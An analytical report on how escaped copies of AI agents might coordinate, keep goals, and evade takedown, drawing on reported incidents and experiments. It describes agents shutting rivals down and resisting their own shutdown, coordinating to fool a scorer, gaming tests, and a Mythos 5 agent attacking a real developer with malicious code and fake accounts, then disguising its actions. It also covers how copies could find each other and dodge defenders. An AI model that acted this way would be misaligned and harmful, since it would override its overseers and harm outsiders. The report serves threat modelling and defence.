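According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them as subagents, which take instructions from another agent. If so, copies of a model without this training might be slower to form a group. But developers have strong commercial reasons to train models this way, because large tasks need many agents.

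Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. In its analysis, it made errors, some of which went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

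The basic numbers are more reliable than the evidence on how well the agents were organised. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to a likely author. How well the agents were organised matters for Cotra's view that they had come more than halfway to a takeover attempt.

### Agents that shut one another down

In August Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had attacked one another. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes several agents running Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic had given them mathematics problems and accidentally put them in the same environment, where they shared files, tools and a limited allowance of requests to outside services. Agents shut down others that were using the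 same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic did not explain how they did this. It said the behaviour fitted a pattern of taking destructive action to achieve goals people had set.

The two groups had different incentives. In July, a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent, and an agent lost little by sharing what it knew. The mathematics agents shared a fixed allowance, so whatever one used left less for the others.

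Escaped copies would probably have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. News of a police operation is just as useful to a copy after it has told the others, but two copies that share a graphics processor each run more slowly. The same population might therefore exchange warnings freely and fight over machines. Even sharing information can have drawbacks. One July agent considered keeping a method to itself, partly because heavy use by the others might lead someone to fix the flaw it exploited.

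Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on conflicts between copies of a model. Three agents running the same model had to rewrite the same program, but each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly killed the others' work.

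The models differed more in how the fights ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although in some of those runs one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents gave up the task their user had set.

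So infighting might help defenders if the copies are weak, but it would be unwise to count on this with stronger ones. Mythos 5 was the model in both the mathematics case and the truces, which suggests that the situation matters at least as much as the model. The agents in the experiment did not have to compete for something they needed in order to keep running, but escaped copies might.

### What contact adds to a group

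Anthropic also tested whether agents achieve more when they can talk to each other. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

But the separate agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the flaws the forum agents found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The forum agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. To measure how much that helped, the researchers would have needed another 45 agents that could search anywhere but not talk to each other.

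Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Agents do worse when they depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together, and all the games were bad. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the changes that agents proposed made it into the finished program, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models. Agents running some newer models avoided clashes by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared the work substantially and still had a high rate of accepted changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

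A thousand copies may therefore be much less than a hundred times as effective as ten. Breaking into many unrelated machines is more like searching for flaws, so large numbers would help the copies spread. Rebuilding after a takedown is more like writing the game, because the copies have to find money and set up servers, and each task depends on the other.

Another of these experiments is relevant to whether a warning would help once it arrived. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, over 400 trials. Groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When groups chose wrongly, agents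 either did not mention what only they knew or did not insist on it once the others seemed to agree.

The first copy to recognise a police operation would be in the same position as the agent with the decisive fact. Weaker models might receive its warning and carry on as before. In July, news spread fast and changed what hundreds of agents did, but it was good news that anyone could test in minutes, whereas a warning that someone is watching is much harder to check.

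### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without messages because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a simulated market, agents acting as competing sellers matched prices to the penny after the researchers had removed every direct channel between them. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, which was enough for them to coordinate.

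The July agents repeatedly invented the same things. About five hours after some agents began exchanging messages, the founder of the main board worked out a different method without knowing about theirs. Two agents also seem to have come up with personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The agents could understand messages so terse that an outsider would struggle with them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because similar models were working on similar tasks.

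Thinking alike can also hurt a group. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no way to agree on turns, so each tried to get in first by sending many requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. If escaped copies all reacted to a raid by trying to rent servers from the same cheap host, the host would probably notice them.

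Anderson worries that if something in a shared environment makes one copy misbehave, it may do the same to every other copy that encounters it, without any of them having planned to act together. Anthropic's report rates the expected harm from this kind of hidden misbehaviour, which appears only in certain contexts, as low. Anderson thinks the report underestimates how widespread such a failure could be. Simultaneous misbehaviour by many copies would therefore be weak evidence of a conspiracy. Investigators would need to find messages between the copies, or see copies doing different jobs that made sense only together.

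### If defenders cut the channels

OpenAI cut off an earlier group of agents a few days before the main incident, apparently without knowing how much they had been using the package store to talk. Heavy traffic from agents had brought the store down on 4 July, and an investigation followed. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' message board. New agents started running late on 7 July, and within about 20 hours some of them were exchanging messages too.

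Anderson uses this case to argue that clearing out groups of agents will favour the most persistent and covert ones. That could happen over many rounds, but it is not needed to explain what happened in July. The founder of the new main board did not know about any earlier one, and the new agents had to work out their methods again. Only the models' tendency to set up improvised message boards, which they had been doing since at least May, carried over. A defender who erases a board removes its information and plans, but any new copy of the same model may start another.

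Copies scattered over rented and hijacked machines, without a shared package store, would find it harder to start again. If their channels failed, each copy would keep its own skills and the notes it had already received, but it would get no new warnings. Division of labour would suffer most, since a copy with one part of a plan depends on others doing theirs. It might wait indefinitely for a reply, as some of the July agents waited for keys that had stopped working to work again.

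Similar reasoning could help the copies find one another. Each copy could think of a public website where the others might look for messages. If 60% of them chose the same site, matching the rate of agreement among the agents that named their code branches, 600 out of 1,000 copies would be back in touch without having arranged anything. The real figure would probably be much lower, because those agents had the same instructions and started together, while scattered copies would have different histories.

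But defenders can run the model too, if its weights are open or its developer helps. They could give it the instructions found on a captured copy and ask where it would go to meet the others. Only one of several runs has to succeed, as with the pass@10 scores in RepliBench. If *p* were 0.6, five runs would find the meeting place about 99% of the time. If *p* were 0.05, only 50 of the 1,000 copies would meet, and 45 runs would still give the defenders a 90% chance of finding them.

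Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Public repositories don't depend on one company's internal network, so they are closer to what escaped copies would need. However, when Anthropic examined a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found a single copy of Claude acting each time, with no attempt to coordinate with others.

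Defenders who find a channel could also leave it open and pose as a copy. Agents on the July board could not verify who was posting until signatures appeared on the last day, and even then an agent could only prove that it was the same author as before. A human investigator who had joined early and posted a key would have looked like another agent. Copies could prevent this by carrying a key from the machine they all came from, though defenders who captured a copy might get the key from it.

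False messages would probably work better on weaker models. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and the agent had no warning that any of them might. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The false reports contradicted the honest ones, so a careful agent could have caught the lies. Copies that shared only one channel would have less to compare if a defender posted false messages on it.

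A message can stop a group of agents without being false. Besides the mathematics case, 凤凰网 describes Anthropic agents that shared a notebook while looking for training data that might make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in the notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and others then refused to continue. A human supervisor didn't look into why the work was going slowly until three days later. In July, an agent also asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after one other agent vetoed it.

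Neither case shows that agents determined to survive would obey a stranger. But against copies that obey their peers this readily, defenders might achieve more by posting a plain instruction to stop than by seizing the board. They could try it on a few copies first, and could still cut the channel if the others began to ignore them.

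## Stable goals across copies and generations

Emotet's operators rebuilt their network after ten months of silence because they still wanted the money. Escaped AI copies could rebuild in the same way only if enough of them kept their goals through a long disruption, while defenders deleted some copies and the survivors made new ones.

### Where an aim is stored

An agent's goals can come from its weights, its prompt or its history. Training leaves general tendencies in the weights, such as persistence at a task or care over people's private data. The prompt contains an explicit goal, which the harness shows the model whenever it runs. The history is everything the agent has recorded since it started, including its memory files and action log, and it contains the smaller goals the agent has set for itself.

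Copying affects an agent's weights, prompt and history differently. The weights file can be copied exactly, so the new agent has the same trained tendencies. The prompt can also be copied exactly, and each new agent in Palisade's chain of machines received the same prompt as its parent. But a new agent may get all, some or none of its parent's history, and the two histories diverge from then on. An agent that uses an AI company's model over the internet copies only text, so the company can change the weights behind all of that agent's descendants at once.

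An agent's history can also change within a single run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when an agent's log outgrows that limit, the harness replaces the older part with something shorter, a step programmers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted. The harness compacted the log before the agent had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

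The researchers restarted this session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Their own method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as either alternative. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction. This is a single case, and the researchers were testing their own method. When the agent lost its plan for meeting the user's request, it still had the request itself. An escaped copy could likewise keep an instruction to survive but lose its plan to leave a particular server before the weekend.

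Writing plans down helps. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that saving progress in files partly reduces reliance on the compacted history, though that history still has some use.

The prompt can also conflict with values trained into the weights. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction told the agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments planted in the code argued for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted very little when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy, abandoning an instruction to anonymise data.

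If a criminal releases copies with a prompt that conflicts with their training, the prompt may therefore influence them less over time. Defenders could try to speed this up by leaving arguments against the prompt in files that the copies are likely to read. The prompt would not weaken in this way, and the arguments would not work, if the criminal had first retrained an open-weight model so that it no longer resisted such prompts.

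### Three meanings of stability

"Stable goals" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others:

- **Persistence:** one agent keeps its aim over a long run.
- **Agreement:** copies that are running at the same time share an aim.
- **Inheritance:** an aim survives while copies make further copies over many generations.

WannaCry trivially had all three, because no copy could alter its own instructions. Stability is therefore not enough to make a worm a criminal operator, though an operator may need some of it.

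### Persistence: one agent over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured persistence in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio, or to maximise profits, and then sent it news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal. The messages never ordered the agent to change its goal. The drift score is

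drift = (share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure) − (share with pressure).

An agent that put 80% of its money into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal greatly reduced the drift. The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a stepping stone, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, except that it did not sell quite all the stocks it had bought earlier.

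To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the stepping-stone phase with one long message of repeated filler. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When the researchers instead filled the history with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. The agents seem to have been imitating their past behaviour more than forgetting their goal, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

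Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 quarters, only the old GPT-4o mini drifted, apart from minor fluctuations in the other models.

These runs are short compared with the work that agents now do, or with a police operation. The transcripts from the July incident at OpenAI often ran to millions of tokens. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson in which agents managed a simulated vending business, went beyond 20 million tokens. It found failures and large differences between models, but those models are now old. The July agents spent days trying to fool their scorer, but that aim would have ended with the test, and none of this evidence covers anything close to ten months of waiting.

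An agent can also persist in a mistake. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes systems in which an early error leads to further conclusions that appear to confirm it, so the run becomes more consistent with each step. An escaped copy that wrongly decided its host was safe might become more sure of this over time.

### Agreement: the "hot mess" debate

Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that more intelligent systems may be less consistent. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out, and their behaviour is often inconsistent and self-undermining. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how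 much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose mistakes have no pattern.

The researchers tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but equally or slightly less coherent on the hardest ones.

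The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as when an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry.

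The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the ratio does not measure how dangerous a model is. For example, a model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 has an error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A better model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error of only 4, but its incoherence is 75%. A very capable system that rarely failed could therefore count as highly incoherent. The post adds that the results on model size were mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The post also rejects any conclusions about superintelligent systems drawn from these experiments.

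In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the team later revised its blog post. Another researcher defended the main idea, arguing that companies work hard to reduce errors but not to change what the remaining errors consist of. If those errors are mostly variance, an unintended goal is less likely to last or to be the same in every copy, unless the company trained that goal into the model by mistake.

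The narrower term fits escaped copies fairly well. Running one model 30 times on the same task is much like running 30 copies, so the experiment bears directly on whether copies would agree. But its tasks had correct answers, and copies can share a goal without giving the same answers. A thousand copies that all sought to stay running might each choose a different hiding place, and so look inconsistent despite having the same goal.

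Differences among the copies could even protect them. Suppose that 100 copies each encounter a decoy that catches a copy 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 are caught is 95% if they respond identically, but only about 0.6% (0.95^100) if they respond independently. Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists correlated failure among agents running the same model as a problem identified in recent experiments.

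Copies could also reduce their variance by pooling their answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. Ten copies voting on whether to abandon a host would decide more consistently than one if they could still communicate, but they couldn't undo an action that one of them had already taken.

### Inheritance: what a new copy learns from an old one

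A new copy that receives its parent's history may repeat its parent's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the investment firm until the model drifted from its goal, then had newer models take over from its transcript. Several that had resisted all pressure on their own continued the drift. Others seemed to recognise the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the correct goal across the experiments. If small copies on poor hardware passed their logs to larger ones, the larger ones might pick up bad habits that they would not have developed alone.

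In another of these experiments, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt halfway through a run. After pursuing the old goal for 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new one. Police who captured a copy and rewrote its prompt might therefore also have to delete its history.

Agents sometimes write a summary for their successors instead of copying a file. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) draws on research into chains of learners, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. Models of these chains predict that the content drifts towards what the learners already expect. Copies with the same weights would tend to expect the same things, so their rewritten aims might drift in the same direction, towards whatever their training made most natural, even if separate lineages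 never communicated.

Escaped copies may lose prohibitions sooner than other instructions. Research that Woolford and Suzuki review found that instructions forbidding an action fade faster under compaction than instructions requiring one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that in some hierarchies of agents, breaches of authorisation became more common as tasks passed through more levels of delegation, even when more of the work got done. A population that began with a prohibition such as "don't attract attention" could therefore become more conspicuous as the instructions passed from copy to copy, unless each copy received the original text.

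### Spreading without an aim to spread

The worm prediction relies partly on selection, which can make a population better at spreading even if none of its copies is trying to spread. This could happen within months.

Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of a population and doubles every 3 days, while all the other copies double every 4 days. After t days, the ratio of the variant to the others is

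(1/99) × 2^(t/3) / 2^(t/4) = (1/99) × 2^(t/12).

So the ratio of variant copies to other copies doubles every 12 days. Going from 1/99 to 1 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the variant reaches half the population after about 80 days. It makes up 9% of the population on day 40 and 91% on day 120, even though no individual copy has changed.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **Heritable differences:** the variant's speed has to come from something that it passes on, such as a line in its prompt or a setting in its harness. A copy that spreads fast because it landed on a badly guarded network has no such advantage to give its descendants elsewhere.
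- **Enough copying:** in a population of 100, the variant is a single copy, and one lucky deletion ends the story. Growth also has to continue. A population of 1,000 would reach about two billion by day 80, and hardware would run out long before then. After that, a new copy could start only where an old one had stopped, and the takeover would slow down.
- **No interference:** defenders who removed the same fraction of both groups each day would leave the 80 days unchanged. But if the variant's extra activity got an additional 5.6% of its copies caught each day, its whole advantage would disappear.

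According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in a paper on evolvable AI that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select for those that escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting.

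The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close this danger is. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* draws an equivalent distinction between domesticated evolution and "going feral". But he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*. *The Selfish Machine*, which examines the limits of evolutionary arguments about AI, makes the same concession for superintelligent systems that reproduce without supervision. An escaped population would already be in the ecosystem scenario, but it is uncertain whether its copies would vary enough for selection to act on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure this.

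Experiments with tiny models show that selection can make self-copying more accurate even when the models couldn't have planned it. In one experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, 100 models with about 27,000 parameters each competed for a fixed amount of computing power. At the start, about 5.5% of a model's offspring were exact copies of it, but after 16 generations 92% were. Two accidental edits accounted for the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and made the models memorise their own code better.

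Information that didn't affect reproduction decayed. One line of models carried 100 such facts, and 26 of them contained errors after 300 steps. A goal that doesn't help a copy multiply will likewise last only as long as the copying is exact.

Selection can even make the copying perfect. In another experiment, models copied their own weights with small random changes. The same two-character edit arose independently in twelve populations and switched the changes off, and those populations stopped evolving. Larger escaped models that copied their weights exactly would lack such changes from the start, and would vary only in their prompts, histories and harnesses.

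Changes to text can also be deliberate, as when an agent writes down what worked and gives the note to its descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing the paper on evolvable AI, stressed that such systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. This would be much faster than selection among random errors, but only if the agent could tell what had worked. The Toronto worm would not have been able to tell reliably, since it needed a rule to make it abandon hopeless attacks.

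### How much stability an operator needs

The Emotet gang had changed its line of business before the takedown, so its aims were not especially stable, but it still recovered. Criminal groups can split or take up a new trade and still change their tactics when the police close in. A commenter in the "hot mess" debate similarly argued that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. Another suggested that a small gain in intelligence might often make up for a large loss of coherence, but admitted to having no evidence for this.

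To act as an operator, a copy has to keep its goal for about as long as the response it is carrying out. Moving to another server may take an hour, and current agents can easily stay on task for that long. Rebuilding after a takedown may take months. If a copy has a 99% chance each day of staying on course, and never recovers once it strays, it has a 74% chance of completing a 30-day plan but only a 5% chance of completing a 300-day one.

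That calculation is too pessimistic for a copy that can recover. A copy that rereads its original instructions every day has regular chances to correct itself, and the text file holding them takes up almost no storage. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that this would not always work, since some models identified the right goal and still followed the pattern of their history. A fresh copy, started with the original prompt and no history, would avoid that problem but lose everything its predecessors had learned about the defenders.

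Copies could also resist removal without sharing a final goal. One copy might be trying to earn money, another to finish a research task and a third to multiply, but all of them need a machine to run on. Each could have a reason to move when a search began, and to warn the others if doing so had no downside. They would be less likely to make sacrifices for each other, such as one copy spending its savings to rebuild another's servers, so police would face many small operators instead of one gang.

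The operator prediction can therefore hold even if the copies drift and disagree a good deal. It is weaker if selection alone can explain what defenders see. A new countermeasure could help distinguish selection from planning. If selection is the only cause, the survivors will be copies that already happened to resist the countermeasure, or descendants of a copy that later changed by chance. Capable agents, by contrast, could work out a defence that no copy had before. Investigators who kept samples from before the countermeasure could check whether the resistant trait was already there.

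## Situational awareness: what the copies know about themselves and their pursuers

When Hugging Face locked out the July agents, investigators reported the reasoning of three of them, and all three treated the lockout as a technical fault. They may well have been skilled enough to respond to a defender, but they didn't know there was one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, though a model can know something about its situation and still not act on it.

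### Four kinds of knowledge

Four kinds of knowledge would affect how an escaped copy responds to removal:

- **Identity:** the copy knows that it is an AI system and that other copies of it may be running.
- **Location and dependence:** it knows which machine it is on, and which hosts, model providers or payment firms could cut it off.
- **Setting:** it can tell a test or a decoy from ordinary use.
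- **Pursuers:** it knows who may be looking for it, what they can see and what they are likely to do next.

| Knowledge | Worm | Criminal operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None, though a fixed check can detect an earlier infection on the same machine | Takes it for granted |
| Location and dependence | Fixed checks, such as which operating system a machine runs | Keeps track of servers, backups and partners |
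| Setting | Fixed checks for signs of a researcher's laboratory | Has to judge whether a machine or a customer is a trap |
| Pursuers | None, though its programmer may have had some | Uses it to decide when to go quiet and what to rebuild |

A fixed check can replace knowledge only in situations its programmer foresaw. After Hutchins registered WannaCry's domain, for instance, the worm's check gave the same result on a hospital computer as in a laboratory.

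A language model starts with much more situational awareness than a worm. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, telling a test from real use, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. In March it rated the best models as robust at the first level and beginning to manage the second. None of the levels specifically covers awareness of pursuers.

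Tests of the second kind of knowledge, where a copy is running and what it depends on, may miss how that knowledge builds up. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme. The reviewers found that most of the situational-awareness tasks were about configuration and that each lasted a single session. An escaped copy with a memory file could learn about its surroundings over weeks. The reviewers also noted that a model without this awareness can still do harm if somebody leaves it the access it needs, such as a leaked password.

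### How often models recognise a test

Most research concerns the third kind of knowledge, because developers need to know whether they can trust their tests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognised a web-research test while taking it, then decrypted the answers.

Some of this awareness grows during ordinary training. In March, OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that followed its o3 model through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When given alignment tests, o3 wrote that it might be in such a test in 2% of samples at the start of this training stage and 20.6% at the end, although the stage itself included no alignment tests.

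The researchers also tracked "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond what the scenario describes. In one scenario, they told the model that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training, but it did not increase significantly when they said that a low score would block deployment.

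Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents. None of the confirmed cases, either there or in ChatGPT, showed awareness of the deployment environment. Models have many chances to learn about graders during training, but presumably very few to learn about police. An escaped copy might therefore look for a grader that isn't there, as the July agents did when they planned around a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform.

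Newer figures are higher but hard to compare. Anthropic had an investigator examine its models' internal activity during simulated audits, and a judge score the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

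Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, counted only awareness that the model put into words. Forkast reports that Apollo found such awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model noticed less or that it wrote down less of what it noticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same difficulty with o3. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between late reinforcement learning and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

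A high detection rate in tests is also incomplete evidence of skill. A model that called every setting a test would get every test right without being able to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes transcripts of both. Even then, sorting transcripts correctly doesn't show that a model knows its own situation, as critics of scheming research have objected.

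### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent broke out of its test environment, and AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

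In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a real developer unconnected to the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it.

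An outside developer warned publicly that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add malicious code again. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer never approved the change.

This is probably the clearest public case of an agent adapting to a defender without being told to. The warning was an unscripted countermeasure by a person, and the agent changed its plan because of it. But the developer was protecting a software project, not trying to find the agent and switch it off. Mythos 5 had also been describing the people it dealt with as "personas" planted by the test's designers.

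### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the harness compact the model's history into a summary. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the agent was on the real internet. For each number of clarifications they tried, they let the model continue 25 times in a simulation with no internet access. They also asked it direct questions about the maintainer separately.

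After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still went on to prepare or carry out the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in three of 25 runs.

The facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a prohibition stopped it in most runs. If this holds for escaped copies, police who capture and question one may be misled about what the others will do. A copy could answer correctly that investigators are tracing its payments and then go on paying in the same way. The prohibition's effect is more encouraging for defenders, but the researchers put it in the agent's own notes, where outsiders normally can't write.

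Other models showed the same mismatch as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

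Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such files in their projects. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, though that was the actual year.

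All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the job. They suspect that training favours models that do this, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to check.

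### What safer results from newer models mean

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Each challenge included an outside party that the agent could wrongly attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
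| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks because the model mostly held back when it ran into difficulties.

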